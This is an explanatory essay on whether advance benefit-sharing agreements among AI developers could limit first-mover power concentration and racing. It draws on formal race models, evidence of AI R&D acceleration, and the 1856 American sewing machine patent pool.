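# Could advance benefit-sharing agreements among AI developers blunt first-mover power concentration?

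## What AI developers would promise each other, and what it is meant to prevent

An advance benefit-sharing agreement is a promise among competitors, made before any of them knows who will win, that the winner will share access, profits, ownership or knowledge with the others or with the public. For example, three AI developers might sign a contract today agreeing that if one of them builds a system that can automate the research and engineering used to improve AI, it will give the other two either access to the system or a fixed share of its profits.

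The contract is meant to limit first-mover power concentration, the economic or political power a developer could gain and keep by reaching a decisive AI capability first. It is also meant to ease race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster and spend less on safety because they have much to lose by coming second. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis's summary of work at the research organisation GovAI, lists making "losing" an AI race seem less harmful among the reasons for sharing. Its subject is countries, but the same reasoning applies to companies, and economists' models of races can be used to test it.

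### Could the first developer stay ahead?

If rivals always catch up within a few months, there is not much power to share out. The main reason to expect a longer lead is that AI can speed up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which systems that do AI research produce more capable systems, which then do the research better.

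Part of that loop was already operating in 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models.

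Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the quality of its algorithms. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the extra progress. They must improve three times as fast as before if they used to account for half of progress, or two and a half times as fast if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.

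Better algorithms come in turn from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need computing power. If labour and experiments matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her estimate is very uncertain, as she says, but even half of it would be a large advantage over a rival without such a system. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain from internal models at about 12 times.

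The word "internal" matters because a developer can use a model for its own research before selling it, or instead of selling it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public releases alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An agreement to share technical knowledge would commit a company to sharing this same kind of information.

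Revenue also pays for more compute, and so for the next model, a cycle Todd calls a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion for January to March 2026, $11.6 billion for April to June and, by press reports, $16.8 billion for July to September, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Its compute and infrastructure expense equalled about 55% of its first-half revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The cycle could also break down. Williams notes that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing power and needs annual revenue on the same scale to recoup it.

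The Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could seize power by launching cyberattacks, wielding political influence or developing new weapons. Nobody has evidence for or against this, but such fears explain why the debate is about power as well as market share.

However, no lead in the industry's recent history has lasted long. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI led in the autumn of 2025, followed by Google and then, by spring, Anthropic, with OpenAI closing the gap again in April. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, behind only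 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

Moonshot then published Kimi's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

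Other measurements show the followers further behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. By early December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Six weeks earlier, it had trailed by three. Part of that change may come from the index itself, since Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions.

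Among public models, followers have kept up even as Anthropic's pace doubled. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But if models improve twice as fast, a three-month lag represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before. Raschka also notes that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, sees a similar split in the wider market, with strong competition among models but structural risks elsewhere in the supply chain. Forethought also reports a sceptical view that hardware would become the bottleneck once AI did the research. This would slow a runaway leader, but it would also favour whoever had already bought the most chips.

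On balance a lasting lead is a live possibility and not yet a fact, which is roughly the situation an advance agreement is for.

### What the winner could share, and with whom

The winning developer can share four things: money, ownership, access to its models, and technical knowledge. It can share them with rival developers or with the public, and the effect depends a good deal on who receives them.

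| | With rivals | With the public |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The winner pays the other developers part of its profits | The winner pays into a fund for citizens or poorer countries |
| Ownership | The developers hold shares in one another | A public fund holds shares and passes on the dividends |
| Access to models | Rivals may run the winning system, perhaps for their own research | The winner offers the system to everyone at low prices |
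| Technical knowledge | Rivals receive training methods, data or model weights | The winner publishes them |

The Windfall Clause, the best-known proposal for AI, belongs in the top right-hand cell. Under it, a company would give away a rising share of extraordinarily large profits. Clare and colleagues use a slightly different scheme, in which they group computing power and know-how as "development resources" and mention shares in AI companies under financial proceeds. Ownership deserves its own row because shares can carry votes, which are valuable even in a year without profits.

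*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay about what the US government might offer other states, distinguishes power-sharing, which changes the relative power of giver and recipient, from benefit-sharing, which leaves it much as it was. In the contract between the three developers, a cheap subscription to the winning system for office work would be a benefit. Permission to run the same system on AI research would be power, since it would let the other two start the loop that put the winner ahead. How much power the winner gives up depends largely on the conditions of access. It can share an older generation of the model, limit its speed, monitor its use, or keep the ability to switch it off, but it gives up most of that control if it hands over the weights.

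The essay concedes that the line between benefit-sharing and power-sharing is blurry, and that lucrative, irrevocable payments start to look like power-sharing. The line is even blurrier between AI developers. A company that puts more than half its revenue into computing would probably do the same with a rival's money, so a profit share paid to a competitor, unlike the same sum paid to a public fund, would be spent on chips within a year or two.

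An agreement that shares only benefits could therefore leave losing developers, or the public, comfortable but dependent. One that shares power spreads out control, but it also gives more parties access to a dangerous system. Clare and colleagues raise that risk, and also the objection that if prices fall and open models spread, the market may distribute the benefits without any agreement.

### Why the promise comes before the win

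Suppose three developers compete for a prize worth 90 units, and the contract obliges the winner to pay 20 to each of the other two. A developer that has already won refuses to sign, because it would keep 50 instead of 90. A developer with one chance in three of winning expects 30 units on average without the contract (a third of 90) and 30 with it (a third of 50 plus two thirds of 20). The average is the same, but the contract removes the chance of getting nothing. A company that would not survive getting nothing should sign, for the same reason that people insure their houses.

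The contract's weakness is that equal terms appeal most to the companies that are behind. If the winner pays *x* to each loser, the contract changes a developer's expected result by *x*(1 − 3*p*), where *p* is its chance of winning. This is positive only when *p* is below one third. A front-runner with a 70% chance expects 63 units alone and 41 under the contract. Overconfidence also makes developers less willing to sign. If each of the three believes its own chance is one half, each expects 45 units alone and 35 under the contract. A cautious developer might still sign, but only if it values the reduced risk at more than those 10 units.

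So the argument works only if the companies admit they are uncertain about who will lead. The changes of leader that Axios describes help, because a company that has lost first place once can imagine losing it again. Secret internal models make agreement harder, because a developer that has privately pulled ahead knows its odds are better than its rivals suppose. Rivals may also read reluctance to sign as a sign of strength and eagerness as a sign of weakness. Terms that take account of each company's position could bring in a leader, but less would be shared.

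Signing an agreement early does not by itself force the winner to pay. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make promises credible, including penalties fixed beforehand, assets in escrow and small reversible steps. It also warns that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might break almost any commitment with few consequences. Companies, unlike states, are subject to courts and governments, which makes a contract between developers easier to enforce as long as the winner remains weaker than those authorities.

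### The legal terms, and the questions for each case

Companies have made similar promises before, mostly about patents. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, to one another or to outsiders, on common terms. In a cross-licence, two or more owners let each other use their patents. Either can include a grantback, a clause requiring a licensee to license its own later improvements back to the licensor or the pool. Grantbacks are the closest precedent for the AI contract because they cover inventions that nobody has made yet. A holdout is a party that stays out of an agreement, or delays joining, to get better terms or to benefit without giving anything up.

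Patents are complements if a product needs all of them, and substitutes if one can replace another. Pooling complements lets a manufacturer avoid bargaining with each owner separately, while pooling substitutes can end competition between their owners. The developers' finished models are largely substitutes, since a customer can switch from one to another, but their research techniques may well be complements.

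This difference matters under antitrust law. Under the per se rule, US courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without hearing their justification. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Companies can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned arrangement. A profit-sharing contract between rivals is awkward to submit, because a company that collects part of a competitor's profits has less reason to undercut that competitor. Antitrust was also a concern in the developers' 2026 talks about slowing down.

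The historical agreements and the AI proposals all face the same questions:

- Who joined, and who stayed out?
- What bound the members once keeping the promise became expensive?
- What did antitrust law make of the agreement?
- What happened to the race, and to the spread of power?

A benefit-sharing agreement can reduce one kind of power concentration while increasing another. Concentration within the group is how unequally power is spread among the developers that sign. Concentration between the group and the rest is how much power the signatories together hold over everyone else. If three developers sign and the winner gives its system to the other two, the three become more equal. But a fourth developer, or a government, now faces three companies with the system instead of one, and all three have a reason to keep it among themselves.

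Sharing benefits with outsiders does not automatically prevent power from concentrating. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that international schemes have rarely corrected imbalances of power and can deepen dependence on the giver. They cite global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but have usually failed to get the resulting pandemic products in exchange.

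## What sharing the prize does to a race, in three models

In the example of three developers with a contract to share a prize of 90 units, each company's chance of winning was fixed. Real companies can improve their chances by hurrying, for example by spending less on safety. Researchers have built mathematical models of races in which developers choose how much risk to take. Adding a sharing promise to such a model shows whether it would change that choice.

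The three models cover different promises: a donation from the winner's profits, a share of the prize for the runner-up, and a transfer of technical knowledge during the race. Their numbers illustrate the incentives and are not estimates based on the behaviour of real AI companies.

### A pledge to give part of the prize away

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and measures how fast the team could go with no precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

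A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the losing teams, where *e*, or enmity, measures how bad they consider a rival's victory, with 1 being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting when *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

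For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If it is ahead by 0.5, it takes no risk, so closer races are more dangerous.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this race a promise that the winner must donate a share τ of the prize to good causes. The number e_wc measures how bad the donation is for a company, on the same scale as enmity. If e_wc is 0.2, a company values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it keeps.

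With enmity of 0.5 and half the prize pledged, winning is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Without the pledge, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.5. The pledge therefore lowers the value of winning by 0.1 and raises the value of losing by 0.15, so the runner-up has less reason to cut corners.

In general, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·e_wc). In the example, this factor is 0.5/0.9, which reduces enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader with a gap of 0.2 can now choose a safety level of 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%.

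That is the result for one particular gap. To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let every capability between zero and μ be equally likely. When μ is at least as large as *e*, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

For two companies with μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, this gives a risk of 22.9%. The reduced enmity lowers it to 13.2%. With five companies the race is more dangerous, because the top two are usually closer together, but the same pledge still cuts the risk from 45% to 29%.

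Pledging money to the rival would reduce the incentive to cut safety more than pledging it to charity. If enmity measures how a company values any part of the prize that ends up in a rival's hands, then with two companies the difference between winning and losing becomes *e*(1 − 2τ). Pledging half the prize to the rival would therefore remove the incentive, while pledging half to good causes would only halve it. But the rival can spend the money on chips.

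### Would the leader stay in?

Bova and colleagues argue that companies gain by joining such a pledge early, before anyone knows who is ahead. They also argue that companies rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, so an early pledge sustains itself.

The claim about joining holds in the example. A company that does not yet know its capability expects a payoff of about 0.58 without the pledge and 0.67 with it. But the gain depends on how much companies value the good causes. If they valued donated money half as much as money they keep, their expected payoff under the pledge would be about 0.53, and they would refuse to join.

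The claim about staying in the pledge is weaker. If the pledge lapses, the leader gets Δ/0.5, up to a maximum of 1. If the pledge stands and the leader is fully safe, it gets 0.9. Once the leader knows its gap, it therefore prefers to have no pledge whenever that gap is larger than 0.45. With two companies and μ = 2, the gap is that large in 60% of cases. In nearly all of them the leader would have been fully safe anyway, so the pledge only lowers its payoff.

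Bova and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because they use a different measure. For each possible gap, they calculate the most a leader could dislike the donation and still accept some pledge, then average over all gaps. They count a leader that is already safe as willing to accept an e_wc of up to 0.5, but by their own inequality, the largest share of the prize such a leader would agree to pledge is zero.

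The claim holds up better in close races. A leader with a gap of 0.2 gets 0.65 with the pledge and 0.4 without it, so it gains by staying. With five companies, the gap exceeds 0.45 in only 28% of cases. Voluntary support for the pledge therefore weakens as the leader pulls ahead. But a company far ahead is also the one most likely to gain outsized power, so an agreement meant to limit that power cannot rely on the leader choosing to stay.

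Bova and colleagues propose making the pledge an assurance contract, which binds only if every competitor signs. This protects each company from being the only one to give money away. It also gives each company a veto, and a company that already knows it is well ahead has a reason to use it. Bova and colleagues do not analyse pledges made by companies with private knowledge of their own capabilities, because signing or refusing would then reveal something about who is ahead.

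Armstrong and colleagues find that learning who is ahead also makes the race more dangerous. With two companies, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither company knows either one's capability. The risk is about 19% if each company knows only its own capability, and 22.9% if each knows both. A small cut in safety gains a company little when it can't see how close its rival is, but a company that knows it is just behind can calculate exactly how large a cut it needs to win.

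### Why a shared disaster may not slow anyone down

In the race above, companies weigh the risk of disaster when they choose how safe to be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the later decision of whether to deploy a finished system before the rival does. Tan finds that the size of the disaster does not affect this decision.

Two players each have the option of deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system is worth *V* if it is safe, which happens with probability π, and deploying it costs *I*. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. The follower, who did not deploy, gets a share *S* of the value. The two payoffs are:

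- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with letting the rival go first. Going first is the better choice once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

For example, let the cost be 1, the chance of safety 0.8 and the loss from disaster 10. If the follower gets nothing, going first is better than coming second once the system is worth more than 1.25. If it is worth 2, the leader expects 1.6 from the prize, minus 2 for the possible disaster and 1 for the cost, a total of −1.4. The follower expects −2, so each player would rather deploy at a loss than come second. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 1.25 to 3.75, the value at which the leader breaks even.

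Sharing raises the value the system must reach before going first pays:

| Follower's share of the prize | Value at which going first pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 2.08 |
| 30% | 3.13 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 45% | 12.5 |
| 50% | Never |

Sharing a small part of the prize has little effect on the race, and most of the effect comes as the split approaches equality. This matters for real agreements because a company may be willing to promise rivals a tenth of its profits but not two fifths.

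Tan also works out how much sharing is enough. The two players together face an expected loss of 4 from disaster, plus the cost of 1, so deployment is worthwhile for the pair only when 0.8*V* exceeds 5, or *V* exceeds 6.25. The table shows that the follower's share must reach 40% to delay deployment until then. This matches Tan's formula for the critical share, (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*), which gives 2/5. At that point both players have an expected payoff of zero, because the leader gets 3 from the prize and loses 3, and the follower gets 2 and loses 2.

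The critical share rises with the size of the disaster, *D*. It is 48.8% when *D* is 100, and it never exceeds one half, however large *D* becomes. With three developers, the limit by the same algebra is a third for each, so the winner would have to give away almost two thirds.

An almost equal split also gives each developer less reason to invest, because one that pays to build and deploy the system ends up with hardly more than one that waits. Economists measured an effect of this kind on research spending at Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers.

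Sharing also fails to address one common motive for racing, the belief that a rival's system would be less safe than one's own. Suppose each player believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.7. If a disaster means a loss of 10, going first seems to avoid an expected loss of 1, which offsets the whole cost of deploying. The prize needed to make going first worthwhile falls from 1.25 to zero, and it stays at zero even with an equal split, because the player is no longer racing for money. Tan finds this belief in public statements by the heads of several AI companies, who have justified moving fast by pointing to the danger of letting someone else lead.

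### If rivals can see each other stop

Tan's comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys and both get zero, which is better than −1.4 or −2. Tan omits it because the race is already under way and each player expects that if it waits, the other will go ahead. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on what the players can see and how they can respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the extra profit from continuing, even against a rival that has stopped, no longer justifies the extra risk. In this model, a larger risk does make firms stop sooner.

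That restraint can break down if news of a stop travels too slowly. It can also break down, however quickly news travels, if each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. In both cases, there are outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When firms trust each other moderately, faster news can do harm, because a firm may wait for its rival to stop first.

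In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh also let firms slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and firms keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is a realistic worry, since AI companies already use unreleased models in their own research.

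These results limit Tan's conclusion to races in which companies cannot see or trust each other. A promise to share the prize is most useful in such races, because it reduces the reward for defecting when nobody would notice in time. Tan also argues that monitoring can calm a race while both sides know that neither is close to deploying, but may set off a sprint when one side sees that the other is close. Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to sprint.

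### How much difference would partial sharing make?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that want to win but also fear a disaster. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Half of the value at stake is a prize for one commercial winner, and every lab keeps an equal share of the rest if there is no disaster. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5.

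In Gan's main example, the labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan reduces the contested prize from half of the total value to a quarter, the labs cut their research to about 8% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%. This is a sensitivity test, but a contract dividing half of the prize equally among the labs would change the equations in the same way.

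Partial sharing looks more useful in this model than in Tan's, but it leaves most of the danger in place. Even if the prize did not depend on speed at all, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%, compared with 6% under a common rule that set the same pace for every lab. The chance is higher without the rule because a lab that speeds up still ignores the risk it creates for the other two.

Sharing knowledge could close that remaining gap. Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each lab's research would then move everyone forward together, so each lab would consider the whole risk. Gan notes that publication would fall short in practice because labs would publish late, keep some research private and inform foreign rivals.

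The figures depend heavily on the assumed danger. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. Ending the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if the assumed danger is 75%, and 69% if it is 25%.

If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the improvement the lab would get if the others were bound too.

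### Trading discoveries for restraint

A promise of money works only if someone can make the winner pay. States have no court that could do this. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a bargain that two rival states would keep without a court.

In their model, each state accumulates ordinary AI discoveries, which bring some immediate benefit. Any discovery may also be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the race and rewards the state that made it. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

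The laggard can offer to stop its own research and give up the breakthrough. In return, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and both act as they would without it.

Both sides gain something. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and fewer accidents happen because only one side is experimenting. The laggard receives a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research. Whether this is enough to keep them both in the deal depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are and how far apart the two sides start:

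- If ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a large gap prevents the race. A laggard that is far enough behind accepts the deal, or gives up without one.
- If they bring a moderate benefit and the breakthrough matters a great deal, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.
- If they bring a very large benefit, no gap will do, because both sides would rather do their own research.

In one example with moderate benefits, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. A laggard that is one discovery behind still has a good chance of winning, so it prefers to race. A leader that is three or more ahead is confident of winning, so it stops sharing. Surprisingly, higher stakes can help the deal work. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to avoid one by sharing.

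The leading AI companies may be too close together for this bargain, because a company whose public models are roughly level with its rivals' has little reason to give up its chance at first place. If one company's internal research then accelerates sharply, the gap could quickly become too large for a deal. There might be only a short time when both sides would agree to one.

Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing discoveries can sustain a deal when paying cash fails. If the leader pays cash and keeps its discoveries, the gap widens every year until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and returns to the race before it happens. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may never begin. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep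 sharing.

Access to a finished model is probably like cash in this respect, because the leader can cut off access and the laggard has learned little about building its own. Between companies, an enforceable contract could make up for the missing threat.

The deal can hold if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research, provided the breakthrough is far off or accidents are likely enough to make cheating unattractive. It can also hold if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. In that case the leader hands over one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule, although a run of bad luck can leave it with nothing to hand over and end the deal.

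Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Several of those countries were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade, which gave the nuclear powers a reason to offer them something in return. The comparison is open to dispute, and Stafford and Trager cite a historian who denies that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade, as well as studies suggesting that civilian nuclear assistance made some countries more likely to seek weapons.

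Among AI developers, this bargain would ease the race by settling who wins. The laggard would get better technology than it otherwise would have, but only the leader would get the breakthrough. The bargain would make first-mover power concentration more certain, unless a separate promise covered the breakthrough.

### How people behave in a simulated race

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round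 after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but the state of the race did, in an analysis of 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind tended to take more risks, and those ahead fewer.

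The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The finding does fit the idea that fear of losing drives people to take risks, and a promise to share the prize is meant to reduce that fear.

According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes the same game with language models as the players, the prize goes to the player who is furthest ahead, or is split if the leaders are tied. Neither experiment changed how much the loser receives, so neither shows that a promise to share the prize would work. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give the loser nothing in some races and 20% or 40% of the prize in others, then compare how often people choose unsafe development.

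### A divisible prize, a winner who pays, and no outsiders

The models also share assumptions about the prize and the people competing for it. Bova and colleagues state that the winner must be able to divide the prize. That is easy when the prize is profits, but not when it is control over a uniquely powerful system.

Suppose, in Tan's example, that half of the prize's value is money and the other half is control, which stays with the winner. Splitting the money equally gives the follower only a quarter of the total. Going first becomes advantageous once the system is worth 2.5, far below the 6.25 needed to protect both players. To reach the critical share of 40%, the winner would have to give up 80% of the money. In Stafford and Trager's model, the two sides share ordinary discoveries but not the breakthrough.

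The winner must also pay after it has won. Bova and colleagues recognise that a company with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Doubt about payment weakens the promise long before anyone wins. If two companies promise an equal split but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the winner will honour it, the promise is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 25% share. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader pays in instalments during the race, so less depends on its behaviour afterwards, though it must still make each payment.

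Finally, the agreement has to include everyone who could win. Suppose two developers agree to split the prize equally, but a third, outside the agreement, is close enough to beat them both. If the outsider wins, it keeps everything. A member that expects the outsider to move next must therefore choose between going first, which leaves it with half the prize, and getting nothing. In Tan's example, the member then gains by going first if the system is worth more than 2.5, whereas with only the two members, an equal split would mean neither ever gains by going first. The members would need to bring the outsider in or be far enough ahead to ignore it.

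The models leave out people who are not racing. Tan judges outcomes only by the two players' losses, and Gan leaves out consumers and any losses beyond the labs' own stakes. An agreement could make the race safer in all these models and still leave a few companies holding most of the power.

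## The sewing machine pool of 1856 and its effect on invention

Patent pools provide evidence of what companies did once they began to share, whereas the race models only predict what companies would do if they had to share a prize. In 1856 the four main owners of American sewing machine patents ended several years of lawsuits by licensing their patents together, forming the country's first patent pool.

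The 1856 pool was a settlement among known winners. The inventions already existed and each party knew which patents the others held, so the pool cannot show whether competitors would sign before anyone knows who will win. It is still useful for studying what happened to invention after the members began to share, and what happened to the companies outside the pool.

### Why nobody could sell a good machine alone

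According to Mossoff's *The Rise and Fall of the First American Patent Thicket*, a practical sewing machine needed ten features. Inventors in several countries had developed them over almost a century, and no one person invented all ten.

Elias Howe's 1846 patent covered a way to make the lockstitch. A needle with an eye near its point carries one thread through the cloth, and a shuttle passes a second thread through the loop. Howe's machine sewed 250 stitches a minute, compared with 40 for a trained seamstress, but its curved needle often broke and it could not sew curved seams. John Bachelder then patented a horizontal table, a vertical needle and a better way to feed the cloth. Allen Wilson, whose company became Wheeler & Wilson, patented improvements that suited lighter machines for the home. In 1850 Isaac Singer combined all ten features in a machine that sewed 900 stitches a minute,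 and he later bought Bachelder's patent.

These patents were complements. Singer's machine was much better than Howe's, but it used Howe's stitch, so Singer could not lawfully sell it without Howe's permission. Howe had the basic patent but not the improvements that made a machine worth buying. He had failed to find customers, and he turned to collecting licence fees.

Howe asked Singer's company for $2,000 in 1850 and for $25,000 in 1851. It refused both times, so he sued it and several other manufacturers. He won his first trial in July 1852 and quickly obtained court orders against the remaining defendants. Wheeler & Wilson and a third manufacturer, Grover & Baker, took licences, and Howe's usual fee was $25 a machine. Singer's company continued to resist. To try to invalidate Howe's patent, it financed Walter Hunt, an inventor who said he had built a lockstitch machine in 1834. The head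 of the Patent Office accepted that Hunt had come first, but ruled that he had abandoned the invention by waiting so long to claim it. Singer's company settled in July 1854, probably for $15,000 plus $25 for each later machine.

After the settlement, the manufacturers began to sue one another over the other features, and Howe, whose licences did not protect him against such claims, became a defendant too. Singer's company alone faced more than 20 suits. The testimony in one case brought by Grover & Baker ran to 3,575 pages. Singer's company sold only 810 machines in 1853 and 883 in 1855.

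### What the four owners agreed

In October 1856 most of the parties were in Albany, New York, for a trial. Orlando Potter, the president of Grover & Baker and its lawyer, proposed that they combine their patents instead. The three manufacturers accepted, but Howe did not. He earned his money from licences, so the freedom to manufacture was worth less to him than to the others, who could not proceed without his patent.

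Howe was a classic holdout, and he received special terms. He would get $5 for every machine sold in the United States and $1 for every machine exported. The pool's other members also promised him that it would have at least 24 licensees, which gave him a steady income.

According to Mossoff, each member paid $15 for every machine it made. A small part of the fee went into a fund for lawsuits, Howe took his royalty, and all four members divided the rest. If they divided it equally, a machine sold in the United States brought Howe up to $7.50 and each manufacturer up to $2.50. A manufacturer recovered little of the fee on its own machines, but it now paid $15 for all the main patents, while Howe had been charging $25 for his alone. In 1860 the pool cut the fee to $7 and Howe's royalty to $1. By the time his patent expired in 1867, he had collected more than $2 million.

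The members continued to compete for customers. They probably stayed in the pool because each still needed the others' patents, so anyone who left would have gone back to court. The pool lasted until its last patent expired in 1877. AI developers might lack this reason to stay in an agreement, because a developer that has reached a decisive capability may need nothing from the companies it has beaten.

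Antitrust law did not constrain the pool, because the United States had none until 1890. Companies accused of infringement argued that the joint legal fund was oppressive, but the courts rejected the argument. Newspapers attacked the pool as a monopoly, and critics accused its members of fixing prices. Mossoff thinks its royalties and uniform prices would probably raise antitrust concerns today.

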